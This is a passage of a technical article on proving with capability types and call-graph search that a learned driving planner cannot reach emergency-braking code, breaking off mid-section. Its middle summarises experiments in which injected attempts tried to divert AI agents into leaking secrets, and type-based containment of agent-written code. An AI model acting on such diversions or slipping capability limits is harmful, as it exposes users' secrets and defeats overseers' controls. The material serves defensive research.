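# Proving by static analysis that a learned driving planner cannot reach emergency safety functions

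## The planner, the emergency function and the claim to be proved

A learned driving planner is a trained neural network that proposes where a vehicle should drive, together with the ordinary code that feeds the network and decodes its output. Many vehicles with such a planner also have an emergency function, separate code that overrides the planner to prevent or soften a crash, for example by braking hard. The protected functions are the other functions in the vehicle's software that start, suppress, reset or adjust the emergency function. The planner must not reach them, because it could otherwise switch off the emergency brake, which protects against the planner's mistakes.

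Call isolation is the property that no execution of planner code leads, through any chain of calls, to a protected function. Engineers could try to prove it before the vehicle moves by static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Two kinds are suitable. In one, each function's type declares which privileged operations the function may use, and the compiler rejects planner code that uses a forbidden one. In the other, a tool builds a call graph, with a node for each function and an edge for each call that one function may make to another, and searches it for a path from the planner to a protected function. Programmers have used both for years, mostly outside driving.

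### One current architecture

NVIDIA, the chip maker, also sells computers and software for automated driving, and it has described its design publicly. The planner is Alpamayo, a family of open "end-to-end" models. Older driving software used separate components to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* (2025) explains that an end-to-end model produces the vehicle's trajectory directly from sensor data. In a press release of 1 December 2026, NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a version for farm, construction, mining and logistics vehicles.

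A conventional, rule-based stack runs in parallel with the model. In a 2026 post about its Halos operating system, NVIDIA lists automatic emergency braking and collision warning among the deterministic functions that act as guardrails for the AI. Automatic emergency braking is the plainest case of an emergency function. (The name Halos is slippery. As the newsletter Turing Post points out, it covers NVIDIA's whole safety programme and sometimes, more narrowly, just the classical guardrails beside the model.)

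An arbiter between the planner and the emergency function selects which command goes to the brakes and steering. A diagram in NVIDIA's Halos product brief (2025) labels the two possible outcomes "Validated E2E Plan" and "Fallback Plan". In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "policy and safety evaluator". TechInformed (2026) reported that it returns to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low. Emergency braking, by contrast, normally responds to an imminent collision however confident the planner is. These descriptions do not specify how the two mechanisms combine.

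NVIDIA introduced the two-stack design in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a level 2 system, which assists a human driver. This system is therefore not an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that European robotaxi, van and truck projects on NVIDIA's platform had not reached full commercial service by October 2026.

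Other developers draw the boxes differently, but a common pattern has a compact form. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as

$$u_k = \pi^{\ell}\big(x_k,\ \pi^{\text{nom}}(\mathcal{I}_k),\ \bar{\sigma}\big)$$

At time step *k*, the ordinary controller, π^nom, turns the available information into a proposed command. The supervisor, π^ℓ, reads that proposal, the vehicle's state *x* and the current mode σ̄ (for example, "sensor fault detected"), then issues the command *u* that the vehicle carries out. The proposal reaches the supervisor as data, so the formula does not require the planner to call any of the supervisor's functions.

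### Why engineers keep the two apart

Verifying software is expensive. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) put the cost of NASA's flight software at over $1,000 a line, compared with $10 to $50 for conventional software. NASA's figure covers a rigorous process but no formal proof, which costs even more. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code, which took 25 to 30 person-years. Where a vehicle relies heavily on machine learning, Jackson and colleagues doubt that verification is feasible at any cost. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can write down exactly what a perception network should output for every image, so there is no specification to prove it against.

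Designers usually make safety depend on a small part of the system. They try to keep the planner out of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to apply to the running vehicle. The Boeing 777, for example, runs a complex, highly optimised controller alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older and simpler 747. The Simplex architecture generalises this design. It runs a complex controller and a conservative one in parallel, and the designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the conservative controller can always keep the vehicle safe. When the vehicle reaches the edge of that region, the conservative controller takes over.

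A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument relies on a small trusted base, Jackson and colleagues point out, it must also show that nothing outside the base can interfere with it and make it fail. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", so the safety case needs evidence that those checks are independent. Some of this evidence comes from the hypervisor in NVIDIA's operating system, a layer of software that isolates safety-critical functions from failures elsewhere. But a hypervisor separates whole partitions of a computer. It does not provide call isolation, which would stop one function from calling another inside the same partition, where a logger or a diagnostics module may sit next to far more critical code.

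### The network itself makes no calls

An inference library combines the network's numerical weights with the sensor data, layer by layer, and returns an array of numbers, which ordinary code then decodes into a path. The array does not call any functions, however badly the network has learned to drive, so the analysis concerns the code around the network.

Developers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the proof, as long as the surrounding code and the inference library stay the same. Evidence from road mileage is easier to invalidate. Jackson and colleagues note that any change to the code is enough, and new weights can change a vehicle's behaviour at least as much as new code.

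The exception is a planner whose output the vehicle treats as instructions. For example, a language-model planner might emit a tool call, meaning the name of a function with some arguments, and a dispatcher would look up the name and run the function. The network's output then selects which function runs, so the analysis has to assume that it could select any function the dispatcher can find. If the planner writes program code for the vehicle to execute, earlier compile-time checks will not have covered that code. Alpamayo produces a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps on the way to a decision, but this would create the problem only if some other code parsed the reasoning and acted on it.

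### A small example

The following program is invented, but each piece of it is ordinary.

```
plan(output):                  # planner
    path = decode(output)
    publish_trajectory(path)   # sends the path to the arbiter
    log_event("new path")

log_event(message):            # logging library
    add message to buffer
    flush()

flush():                       # logging library
    if buffer is full:
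        write buffer to disk and empty it
        on_full()              # a stored callback

reset_monitor():               # diagnostics module
    suppress_brake()           # PROTECTED
    set fault counters to zero

# at start-up, the diagnostics module runs:
on_full = reset_monitor
```

A callback is a function that one module stores so that another module can run it later. Here the diagnostics team wanted its fault counters to restart with each new log file, so it registered `reset_monitor()` to run whenever the buffer fills. Zeroing the counters might set off a false alarm, so `reset_monitor()` first suppresses the brake, which would be a sensible precaution on a car parked in a workshop.

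On the road, one planning cycle in every few thousand therefore runs `plan()`, `log_event()`, `flush()`, `reset_monitor()` and `suppress_brake()`, in that order. Neither the planner's source file nor the logging library's contains the name `suppress_brake`, so a reviewer who read either one closely would find nothing wrong. The fault does not depend on how well the network drives, but if the planner logs additional events in heavy traffic, the buffer would fill fastest there and the fault would occur most often.

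### Three different claims

Call isolation does not hold for this program. It would hold if the diagnostics team removed the registration and no other path to a protected function existed. Even then, it would not prove that the planner can no longer affect the emergency function, which is a much stronger claim.

Even without calling a protected function, the planner might overwrite memory that the emergency function reads, send messages faster than the arbiter can handle them, or use so much processor time that the emergency function runs late. Timing is a current concern with large models. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) starts from the need for reasoning models that fit the constraints of an onboard system.

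Most designs cannot satisfy, and do not try to satisfy, the literal claim that the planner has no influence by any route. In the formula from Zheng and colleagues, the supervisor reads the planner's proposal, so the proposal influences it by design. Engineers instead ask for freedom from interference, a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It means the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and could violate a safety requirement. A bad path that the arbiter reads and rejects influences the arbiter without interfering with it, whereas a log message that disables the brake is interference. Call isolation is evidence that the planner does not interfere through function calls, and the other routes need separate evidence.

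A further claim is that the emergency function prevents harm whatever the planner does. This claim concerns physics and sensors as much as software. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), show what a proof of it can look like. They use a formally proved monitor to restrict a learning algorithm to safe actions, and assume nothing about how the algorithm chooses among them. The guarantee holds as long as the differential equations that describe the vehicle's motion are accurate, and call isolation does not make them more accurate. The radar of a perfectly isolated emergency brake can still miss a motorcycle, and Jackson and colleagues observe that automatic emergency braking might act too late to prevent a collision even when it works as designed.

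The claims are connected. If the planner had no influence on the emergency function, call isolation would follow, since suppressing the brake is a form of influence. A proof that the brake prevents harm normally assumes that nothing switches the brake off, and call isolation is part of what would justify that assumption. Without call isolation, the proof could be mathematically correct but describe a monitor that was not active at the time.

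### What static analysis adds to testing

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and observes what happens. Suppose the log buffer in the example holds 4,096 messages, and `plan()` runs ten times a second and logs one message each time. The buffer first fills after just under seven minutes. A test suite made of one-minute scenarios, each from a fresh start, would never run the callback, however many scenarios it contained. A long road test would run the callback, but the testers might see nothing unusual unless the car needed its emergency brake just then.

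Static analysis can account for the callback without waiting for the buffer to fill. A suitable tool reads the stored call inside `flush()`, works out which functions the callback could be, and treats each of them as possible. Fulton and Platzer justify this kind of reasoning for physical disturbances by noting that one with a probability of only 5% may still occur at some point in an extended drive, so a safety argument cannot leave it out. The same reasoning applies much more strongly to a callback that runs every seven minutes.

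Soundness makes such an analysis a proof. A sound analysis includes every behaviour that can occur, though it may also include some that cannot. Let *B* be the set of call chains that the running program can produce and *A* the set that the analysis considers. Soundness means that *B* ⊆ *A*. If no chain in *A* runs from the planner to a protected function, then no chain in *B* does either, and call isolation holds for every input, including untested ones.

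An analysis that never misses a possible call can raise false alarms. For example, if the diagnostics module registered its callback only in workshop mode, and `plan()` never ran in that mode, an analysis that ignored modes would still report a path to `suppress_brake()`. An engineer would then have to restructure the code or show by hand that the path can't be taken. Better tools reduce the number of false alarms but cannot eliminate them, because no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether a given function will ever run. Many widely used static analysers are designed to raise fewer false alarms, even though they miss some behaviour as a result. They are good at finding bugs, but a clean report from one of them does not prove call isolation.

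Statistical testing can still measure how often the whole vehicle crashes, which static analysis does not address, but it is slow. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers.

### Whether anyone has tried it on driving software

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to demonstrate call isolation for a learned driving planner, whether through capability declarations in types, call-graph analysis or both. NVIDIA's safety report lists code inspection, structural and functional testing, fault injection and dependent failure analysis. It also mentions static and dynamic code analysis as part of the company's security work. It does not describe a proof that the planner cannot call the emergency code. A developer could be running such a check privately.

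The closest published work on a vehicle is by Jackson and colleagues, who built their architecture into a race car. The main controller must give the monitor signed sensor readings as evidence that a proposed action is safe, and the team formally verified the monitor's check of the laser-scanner evidence. This result covers what the monitor accepts, but it assumes that the rest of the software cannot switch the monitor off. The logging example breaks that assumption. The expectation that the two static checks would catch such a fault in a real driving stack is therefore an inference from their record on other software.

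## Declaring in types what the planner may do

In the logging example, any module can call `suppress_brake()` by writing its name. The object-capability model, a design for secure programs with roots in 1960s operating systems, prevents this. A capability is an unforgeable program value that code must hold to perform a given operation, and code that lacks one can get it only if other code passes it on. *LACUNA* (2026), a paper about programs with gaps that an AI agent fills in, states the resulting rule that code filling a gap cannot use a capability that is not in scope there.

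To apply the model to the vehicle, engineers would turn `suppress_brake()` from a global function into a method of an object, say `BrakeControl`. Start-up code would pass this object to the emergency function and the diagnostics module, but not to the planner.

That alone does not remove the fault. The diagnostics module has good reason to hold the object, but it can wrap the object in a callback and pass that to the logger. The planner can then trigger the callback without holding a `BrakeControl`. Older capability languages such as E and Joe-E would allow this. They rely on run-time mechanisms alone, as Odersky, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). The compiler can catch the fault only if the callback's type records what the callback carries.

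### Effects and captured values

An ordinary function type gives a function's inputs and result, and an effect system adds what else the function may do while it runs. *Koka* (Leijen, 2014) describes a research language of that name whose compiler infers effects from the code. If a function's type lacks the exception effect, for example, the function will never throw an unhandled exception. For the vehicle, engineers could define a `brake` effect. `suppress_brake()` would have this effect, and so would every function that calls `suppress_brake()` directly or indirectly. If `plan()` were one of those functions, the compiler would report a conflict with its declared type, which would not include `brake`.

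Callbacks make effects harder to declare in types. The effects of `flush()` depend on the function stored in `on_full`, so the type of `flush()` needs a variable for the callback's effects. *System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) objects that a naive version of this approach adds a parameter to the type of every function that takes another function, which is too intrusive for existing code.

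Capture checking, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3, tracks values instead of effect labels. Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* defines the notation. The type `T^{x}` describes a value of ordinary type `T` that may hold the capability `x` and no other, and the set in braces is its capture set. `T^` may hold any capability. Function types come in three forms:

- `A -> B` is a pure function, which holds no capabilities.
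- `A ->{x} B` may use `x` and nothing else.
- `A => B` may use any capability.

A function's capture set declares which capabilities the function may use. The compiler works out which capabilities the function's body uses and checks that the set allowed by the context covers them. A set C₂ covers C₁, written C₁ <: C₂, if each capability *c* in C₁ is either in C₂ itself or holds only capabilities that C₂ covers. The second condition allows for intermediate objects. For example, {disk} covers {logger} if the logger holds only the disk. A further rule deals with class parameters.

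Suppose a callback uses a brake capability. Its type is `() ->{brake} Unit`, where the empty parentheses mean that it takes no argument and `Unit` means that it returns no useful result. A function that accepts only pure callbacks requires the type `() -> Unit`. The compiler would accept the callback only if `{brake} <: {}` held, but the empty set does not cover `{brake}`, so compilation fails. The compiler rejects the callback even if it would suppress the brake only in a situation that never arises, because a capture set is an upper bound on what the function can use.

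### The logging example with types

Here is the earlier program in outline, in Scala's notation. `Disk`, `ArbiterPort` and `BrakeControl` are all capabilities, and dots stand for omitted code.

```
class BrakeControl extends SharedCapability:
  def suppress(): Unit = ...               // PROTECTED

class Diagnostics(brake: BrakeControl):
  def resetMonitor(): Unit =
    brake.suppress()
    ...                                    // set fault counters to zero

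class Logger(disk: Disk, onFull: () -> Unit):
  def logEvent(message: String): Unit =
    ...                                    // runs onFull() if buffer is full

class Planner(arbiter: ArbiterPort, logger: Logger^):
  def plan(output: Output): Unit =
    arbiter.publish(decode(output))
    logger.logEvent("new path")

def startUp(disk: Disk, arbiter: ArbiterPort, brake: BrakeControl) =
  val diagnostics = Diagnostics(brake)
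  val logger = Logger(disk, () => diagnostics.resetMonitor())      // A
  val planner: Planner^{arbiter, disk} = Planner(arbiter, logger)  // B
```

The planner receives a port to the arbiter and a logger. It receives no `BrakeControl`, so nothing inside the class can call `suppress()` directly.

The start-up code gives the brake to the diagnostics module, and the compiler infers the type `Diagnostics^{brake}` for the result. On line A, the diagnostics team registers a callback that uses `diagnostics`. The callback therefore has type `() ->{diagnostics} Unit`, but the logger requires `() -> Unit`. The compiler looks up what `diagnostics` holds, finds the brake, and reports an error on that line, so the program does not compile. Without this check, the fault would have appeared after seven minutes of driving.

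If the logger's parameter were `onFull: () => Unit`, it would accept any callback, and line A would compile. The logger would have the type `Logger^{disk, diagnostics}` because it keeps the callback. The error would move to line B, where the declaration limits the planner to the arbiter and the disk. The planner holds the logger, the logger holds `diagnostics`, and `diagnostics` holds the brake, but `{arbiter, disk}` does not cover the brake.

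The compiler catches the fault at line B only because the programmer declared the limit there with `: Planner^{arbiter, disk}`. Without that annotation, the compiler would infer `Planner^{arbiter, logger}` and accept the faulty program. Writing the inferred type by hand would not help, because it permits the logger and whatever the logger holds, so the declaration has to name the underlying capabilities.

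A logger that accepts only pure callbacks is safe but nearly useless. A function that returns nothing and holds no capabilities can hardly do anything, and if the compiler also tracks changes to memory, the callback cannot even set the fault counters to zero. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, offer a middle way. They let programmers sort capabilities into a tree of kinds and exclude a whole kind at once. The vehicle's engineers could define a kind called `Protected`, put `BrakeControl` in it, and declare the callback as

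```
onFull: () ->{any.except[Protected]} Unit
```

The compiler would then accept a callback that clears the counters and reject one that suppresses the brake. The diagnostics team would have to split `resetMonitor()` into two functions, which would probably have been the better design from the start. The exclusion also covers kinds that another module later adds beneath `Protected`, even if a supplier compiles that module separately. It does not cover a new function that needs protection if its author forgets to put it under `Protected`.

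Mathematical proofs give good evidence that these rules are sound. Xu and colleagues proved in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that a program which passes their type rules performs only the reads and writes that its capture sets authorise. Pham and colleagues proved a similar result for kinds. But both proofs cover small models of the language, and the Scala compiler is far larger than either, so the compiler remains in the trusted base.

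### Three conditions on the language and the vehicle

Odersky and colleagues designed their system for AI agents that carry out tasks by writing and running code. The agent writes a Scala program, which the system runs only if it compiles. For the types to guarantee anything, Odersky and colleagues require the language the agent writes in to have three properties: capability safety, capability completeness and local purity.

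Capability safety means that code can neither forge a capability nor lose track of one. It depends on memory safety and strong typing, so no code in the planner's process may access memory unsafely. A buffer overflow in the inference library, for instance, could overwrite the logger's stored callback with the address of `suppress()`, and no type would show the change. Engineers would have to write such a library in a memory-safe language or run it in a separate process. They would also have to keep the planner from accessing the `BrakeControl` constructor, or it could create its own instance.

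Capability completeness means that capabilities control every safety-relevant effect, except those the system confines at run time. This is the hardest condition for a vehicle to meet. The original program fails it because `suppress_brake()` is a global function that needs no capability. Raw device writes also violate it. A brake command normally ends up as a message on the vehicle's internal network or a value in a hardware register, and code that can write arbitrary bytes to either one can imitate the command without a `BrakeControl`. Engineers would therefore have to list every route to the brake hardware and put each behind a capability. For example, they would replace a general-purpose network writer with several objects that can each send only certain messages. The compiler can't detect a missed route, because it checks how code uses capabilities, and a function that writes to the brake's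 register without one looks like any other function.

Completeness can be achieved without rewriting the whole stack so that every function passes capabilities to the next. Classical object-capability languages forbid global capabilities because any code could use them. Odersky and colleagues explain that tracked types make them acceptable, because a function that uses a global capability has it in its capture set, and a global object that refers to one must declare the dependency in a `uses` clause. A team could keep one global brake object and still see from the types which functions use it.

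The system confines some effects, such as exceptions, at run time. Division by zero and running out of memory can happen almost anywhere, so Scala doesn't track them as capabilities here. The system instead catches the exception and turns it into an ordinary value. In a vehicle, engineers would have to examine the code that handles the planner's exceptions. If that code reset the brake monitor after a planner crash, a planner fault could suppress the brake even though the planner held no capability to do so.

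Local purity means that a type can restrict one computation to a given set of capabilities, possibly none. Odersky and colleagues use it to protect secrets. They keep each secret in a wrapper that accepts only pure functions, which can compute with the secret but cannot send it anywhere. In a driving stack, the natural candidates for this restriction are the logger's callbacks and the decoder that turns the network's output into a path. The rest of the stack can have whatever effects it needs.

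### Escape hatches and who answers for them

Scala, like most practical languages, lets programmers bypass its type system. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a subset of the language that forbids most of these bypasses. Mazur announced it as an experimental feature in *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* The planner team could compile its code in this mode, but the modules around the planner would still contain code that breaks the mode's rules.

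| Escape hatch | How it defeats the check | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Casts and unchecked pattern matches | They can give a function that holds the brake a type that shows nothing | The programmer who wrote the cast; safe mode rejects it |
| Reflection | Code looks up a method by name while the program runs | The programmer who used it; safe mode rejects it |
| Scala's `caps.unsafe` module | It provides tools for switching off parts of the check | The programmer who used it; safe mode rejects it |
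| Native code and external programs | They run outside the language that the compiler checks | Their supplier, and the engineers who isolate them |
| Modules marked `@assumeSafe` | Safe code may call them although they need not obey safe mode's restrictions | The programmer who added the mark |
| Objects passed in as parameters | They may come from a module that uses unsafe features | The designer of the object's interface |

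According to Scala's reference page, `caps.unsafe` includes a cast that removes a capture set and a wrapper that leaves the use of capabilities unrecorded. With either one, the diagnostics team could get its callback past line A.

`@assumeSafe` deserves the most attention, because a working system cannot do without it. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* points out that a program written entirely in safe mode could not print its result. A trusted module has to do the printing, and safe code cannot apply the mark to itself. The documentation's example of a legitimate use is a cache that stores earlier results in an untracked variable. Callers can't observe the variable, so the cache behaves like a pure function. A logger that kept its callback in an untracked variable could look just as harmless to a hurried reviewer, but it would bring back the original fault. A safety team would therefore want to review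 every `@assumeSafe` module independently of the planner team.

Safe mode also relies on a part of the standard library that the compiler assumes to be safe. Odersky and colleagues cite proofs for the underlying type system, but they say that no one had yet given a full soundness argument for safe mode itself when they wrote their paper.

### The experiments with software agents

Odersky and colleagues tested whether their system stops agents from leaking secrets. They gave each agent a software project that contained passwords and confidential documents, and counted a trial as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output. They ran two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, through the same 131 trials with and without type protection. Of these 131 trials, 120 combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attempts to divert the agent. In the other 11, the user's own request was malicious.

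With type protection, neither model leaked a secret in any trial. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11, which gives security rates of 98.5% and 91.6%.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. Sonnet resisted 129 of the 131 attempts without types, so only two of its trials could show a benefit from them. Even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 131 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The trials are a useful check for obvious holes in the implementation, but the case for the method depends on the type rules.

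The researchers also tested whether agents do worse when they write typed programs than when they request one tool at a time, as is usual. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, all three models tested scored higher with typed programs in both the airline and retail tasks, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with typed programs and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems. The compiler rejected between 0.3% and 8% of programs at the first attempt, depending on the model and task.

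Results were more mixed against CaMeL, a rival defence that tracks data while the program runs. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high model, the typed system completed 53% of a set of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the typed system completed 64% of a set of travel tasks and CaMeL completed almost none. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable overall, which is generous given differences this large.

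### From software agents to a vehicle program

The type rule applies here without change. A function cannot use a capability outside its capture set, whether the function would leak a password or suppress a brake, and whether a person or a language model wrote it.

An agent writes a new program for each request, so the compiler has to check code continually while the agent works. The vehicle is easier in this respect, because the code around a driving planner is fixed when the manufacturer releases it. The manufacturer can compile that code once, engineers can correct the errors before release, and the result holds for every journey until the next software update. The task-performance figures measure how well language models write Scala, so they are relevant to a vehicle only if a language model writes the code around the planner.

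Completeness is harder to achieve in a vehicle than in the experiments. There, a small library was the only gateway between the agent's code and the outside world, and the reusable part of the system came to about 1,000 lines. A vehicle has device drivers, message-passing software and modules from several suppliers, any of which might offer another route to the brake. The agent researchers could build their gateway from scratch, but a vehicle manufacturer would have to find and close routes in existing software.

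Some evidence suggests that converting existing code is manageable. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that Scala's collections library, about 30,000 lines, needed only a few simple changes. By July 2026, Pham and colleagues had capture checking working on about 82% of the standard library, or 45,146 of 54,992 lines. They needed only 165 annotations to describe kinds of capabilities precisely. But library code mostly rearranges data in memory and rarely touches hardware, so we can only guess how much work a driving stack would need until someone tries to convert one.

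Using Scala is another obstacle because its programs usually run on the Java virtual machine, which occasionally pauses them to reclaim memory. These pauses are tolerable for an office assistant but awkward for a planner with a deadline every 100 milliseconds.

### Declared and inferred capabilities

Line B in the example compares two sets. One is the set that the engineer declared, and the other is the set that the compiler inferred from the code. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, sets out this comparison for "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Each skill has an access level for each resource, and the levels run from NONE through READ and WRITE to ADMIN. For each resource, the argument is a chain of two inequalities:

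$$\text{actual} \sqsubseteq \text{inferred} \sqsubseteq \text{declared}$$

The symbol ⊑ means "no higher than". If both inequalities hold for every resource, the skill never exceeds its declaration. In the logging example, the engineer would declare WRITE for the arbiter and the disk and NONE for the brake. The analysis would follow the callback, infer WRITE for the brake, and report a violation because WRITE is higher than NONE.

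The first inequality is the main risk, because it holds only if the inference misses nothing. Bhardwaj's tool infers access from patterns such as web addresses and shell commands. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.15%. Those figures imply that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. Bhardwaj proves a soundness theorem but acknowledges that the guarantee covers only behaviour that the analysis models. A capture checker is more reliable, since it derives each set from every expression in the function. Its first inequality depends on whether the type rules are sound and escape hatches are controlled.

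Declaring the planner's capabilities is useful even though the compiler can infer them, because the inferred set changes with the code. If a programmer later adds a call that gives the planner access to the brake, the inferred set grows, possibly without anyone noticing. With a declaration, the same edit produces an error, and the programmer has to remove the call or change the declaration. A reviewer is much more likely to notice a change to the one line that lists the planner's capabilities than a new call deep inside a logging library.

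### Harmless permissions that combine

A declaration can contain only capabilities that are harmless on their own and still permit a harmful result. Suppose the emergency function reads a configuration file when it starts, and one setting in the file turns it off. Code that can only edit the file cannot affect an emergency function that is already running, and code that can only restart the function makes it read the same settings again. Code with both permissions can switch the function off, even though `BrakeControl` appears nowhere in the code's capture set.

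Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, analyses such combinations with rules of the form (*S*, *T*): whoever has all the capabilities in the set *S* can obtain those in *T*. Let *A* be the capabilities that the code starts with and *F* the list of rules. An algorithm then builds up everything the code can reach:

$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup \{\, T : (S,T) \in F,\ S \subseteq C_i \,\}$$

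The algorithm stops when a step adds nothing new. In the example, *A* contains "edit configuration" and "restart emergency function", and one rule derives "disable brake" from the two together. The first step adds "disable brake", so the algorithm reports the combination. If *A* contained only one of the two permissions, the rule would never apply.

A graph in which each arrow leads from one permission to another cannot represent this rule directly. If it has an arrow from "edit configuration" to "disable brake", the analysis would raise a false alarm for every module that edits the file, but without that arrow it would miss the combination. An extra node meaning "has both" solves the problem, as Spera acknowledges, but someone has to know to add it.

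The two permissions need not belong to the same module. The planner might be able to edit the file, and a separate supervisor might restart the emergency function every night. Each module could pass its own review, and together they could still turn off the brake. The analysis must therefore start from the combined permissions of all the modules that run together. When it finds a dangerous combination, the usual remedy is to narrow one of the permissions. For example, if the logger could write only to its own folder instead of the whole disk, it could not edit the configuration file.

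Spera examined 900 recorded runs in which software agents used several tools, and found steps with joint prerequisites in 42.6% of the runs. That figure includes harmless combinations, so it does not show how often dangerous ones occur. Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has a provisional patent on the method, but acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. For a vehicle, the main weakness is that the list of rules may be incomplete. The algorithm finds every consequence of the rules it is given, but engineers must first realise that a configuration file and a restart can together disable a brake, and write a rule for it.

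### What Scala, Rust and C++ can enforce today

Scala 3 comes closest to the full check. Odersky and colleagues describe it as the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in types, but Scala's documentation calls capture checking, the feature that does this, "highly experimental and unstable". Mazur reports in *Scala 3.9 LTS released!* that the long-term-support version of September 2026 made only one new language feature stable, and it is unrelated to capabilities. A manufacturer that relied on capture checking would be basing its safety argument on a tool whose rules may change.

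Rust is a more realistic language for a vehicle, since it provides memory safety without garbage-collection pauses. If `BrakeControl` has a private field, code outside its module can create a `BrakeControl` only by calling that module's functions or by using an `unsafe` block. A team can forbid `unsafe` blocks in its own package, but the packages it depends on may contain them.

Rust falls short on callbacks. Its compiler tracks what a callback borrows, but the purpose is to prevent conflicting access to memory. Xu and colleagues give the example of a function that logs the length of a list. Rust does not let other code add to the list while the program still needs that function. However, the ordinary type for a stored callback, `Box<dyn Fn()>`, does not list the values inside it, so a Rust logger with a parameter of that type would accept the faulty callback.

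Programmers can work around this in two ways. A logger that takes a plain function pointer, `fn()`, accepts only functions that carry no values with them, which excludes any callback that holds a `BrakeControl`. Alternatively, the engineers can use Rust's `Send` marker, which identifies values that may safely move between threads. They define `BrakeControl` so that neither the object nor a reference to it is `Send`, and make the logger accept only `Send` callbacks. The compiler will then reject `reset_monitor()`. This achieves roughly what `any.except[Protected]` does in Scala, but it works for only one kind of capability and prevents legitimate code from moving the brake object between threads. Neither workaround is complete, because ordinary Rust code can open any file the operating system allows, including files that represent hardware devices.

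C++, the language of much of today's driving software, enforces the least. A private constructor makes it harder for other modules to create a `BrakeControl`, but a cast or a stray pointer can get around it. The standard callback type, `std::function<void()>`, accepts almost any function that takes no arguments, regardless of what it captures. A programmer can even copy the declaration of `suppress_brake()` into the planner's source file and call it from there, and the program will normally compile and link. A team with an existing C++ stack can adopt the capability style as a convention and check it in code review, but the compiler will not prove call isolation, so the team has to get that evidence by analysing the calls.

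## Searching the call graph for a path to the emergency code

Engineers give an analysis tool a list *E* of the planner's entry points and a list *P* of the protected functions. The tool builds a call graph of the whole program and works out which functions the planner can reach.

```
reached  = E
worklist = E
while worklist is not empty:
    take a function f out of worklist
    for each edge f -> g in the call graph:
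        if g is not in reached:
            add g to reached and to worklist
report isolation if reached and P share no function
```

The loop stops when no edge leads to a new function. *KubeCap* (2026) uses the same method to work out which privileges cloud programs written in Go need. It starts from a program's entry functions, follows calls until it finds no new functions, and records the system calls along the way.

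The list *E* must contain every planner function that outside code can call. Besides `plan()`, that includes start-up code, timer handlers and any callback the planner passes to another module. If an entry point is missing, the search will miss any code reachable only from it, so the safest choice is to put all of the planner's functions in *E*.

The search takes time proportional to the number of functions plus the number of edges, because each function enters the worklist at most once and the loop examines each edge at most once. Building the graph takes much longer.

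An empty intersection proves call isolation only if the graph is sound, meaning here that it has an edge for every call that can occur. In a sound graph, if any chain of calls could lead from the planner to a protected function, the loop would follow it and the intersection would not be empty.

If the graph lacks one of those edges, the argument fails, and the tool may report isolation for a program in which the planner can switch off the brake. Missing edges are common. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) uses 1,459 run-time calls that were missing from the graphs built by three Java tools.

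### Two runs on the logging example

In the logging example, *E* contains `plan()` and *P* contains `suppress_brake()`. Leaving out the disk routines, the direct calls, where the source code names the function, give these edges:

```
plan          -> decode, publish_trajectory, log_event
log_event     -> flush
reset_monitor -> suppress_brake
```

If the tool records only direct calls, the search adds `decode()`, `publish_trajectory()` and `log_event()`, then `flush()`, and stops. It has not found `suppress_brake()`, so the tool wrongly reports isolation. The graph has no edge for the call `on_full()` inside `flush()`, because `on_full` is a variable and the source code does not show which function it holds.

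A simple rule is to assume that such an indirect call can reach any function whose address the program takes and whose signature (the types of its parameters and result) matches the call. A program takes a function's address when it uses the function as a value, for example by storing it in a variable.

The call `on_full()` passes no arguments and expects no result. In this program only `reset_monitor()` qualifies, because the start-up code stores it. (`suppress_brake()` has the same signature, but the program only ever calls it by name.) The tool adds an edge from `flush()` to `reset_monitor()` and repeats the search. This time it reaches `suppress_brake()`, and if it has recorded how it reached each function, it can print the whole path:

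```
plan -> log_event -> flush -> reset_monitor -> suppress_brake
```

### Narrowing the targets of an indirect call

A real vehicle program may contain hundreds of functions that take no arguments and return nothing. Signature matching would connect `flush()` to every one whose address the program takes, and many of the resulting paths could never occur.

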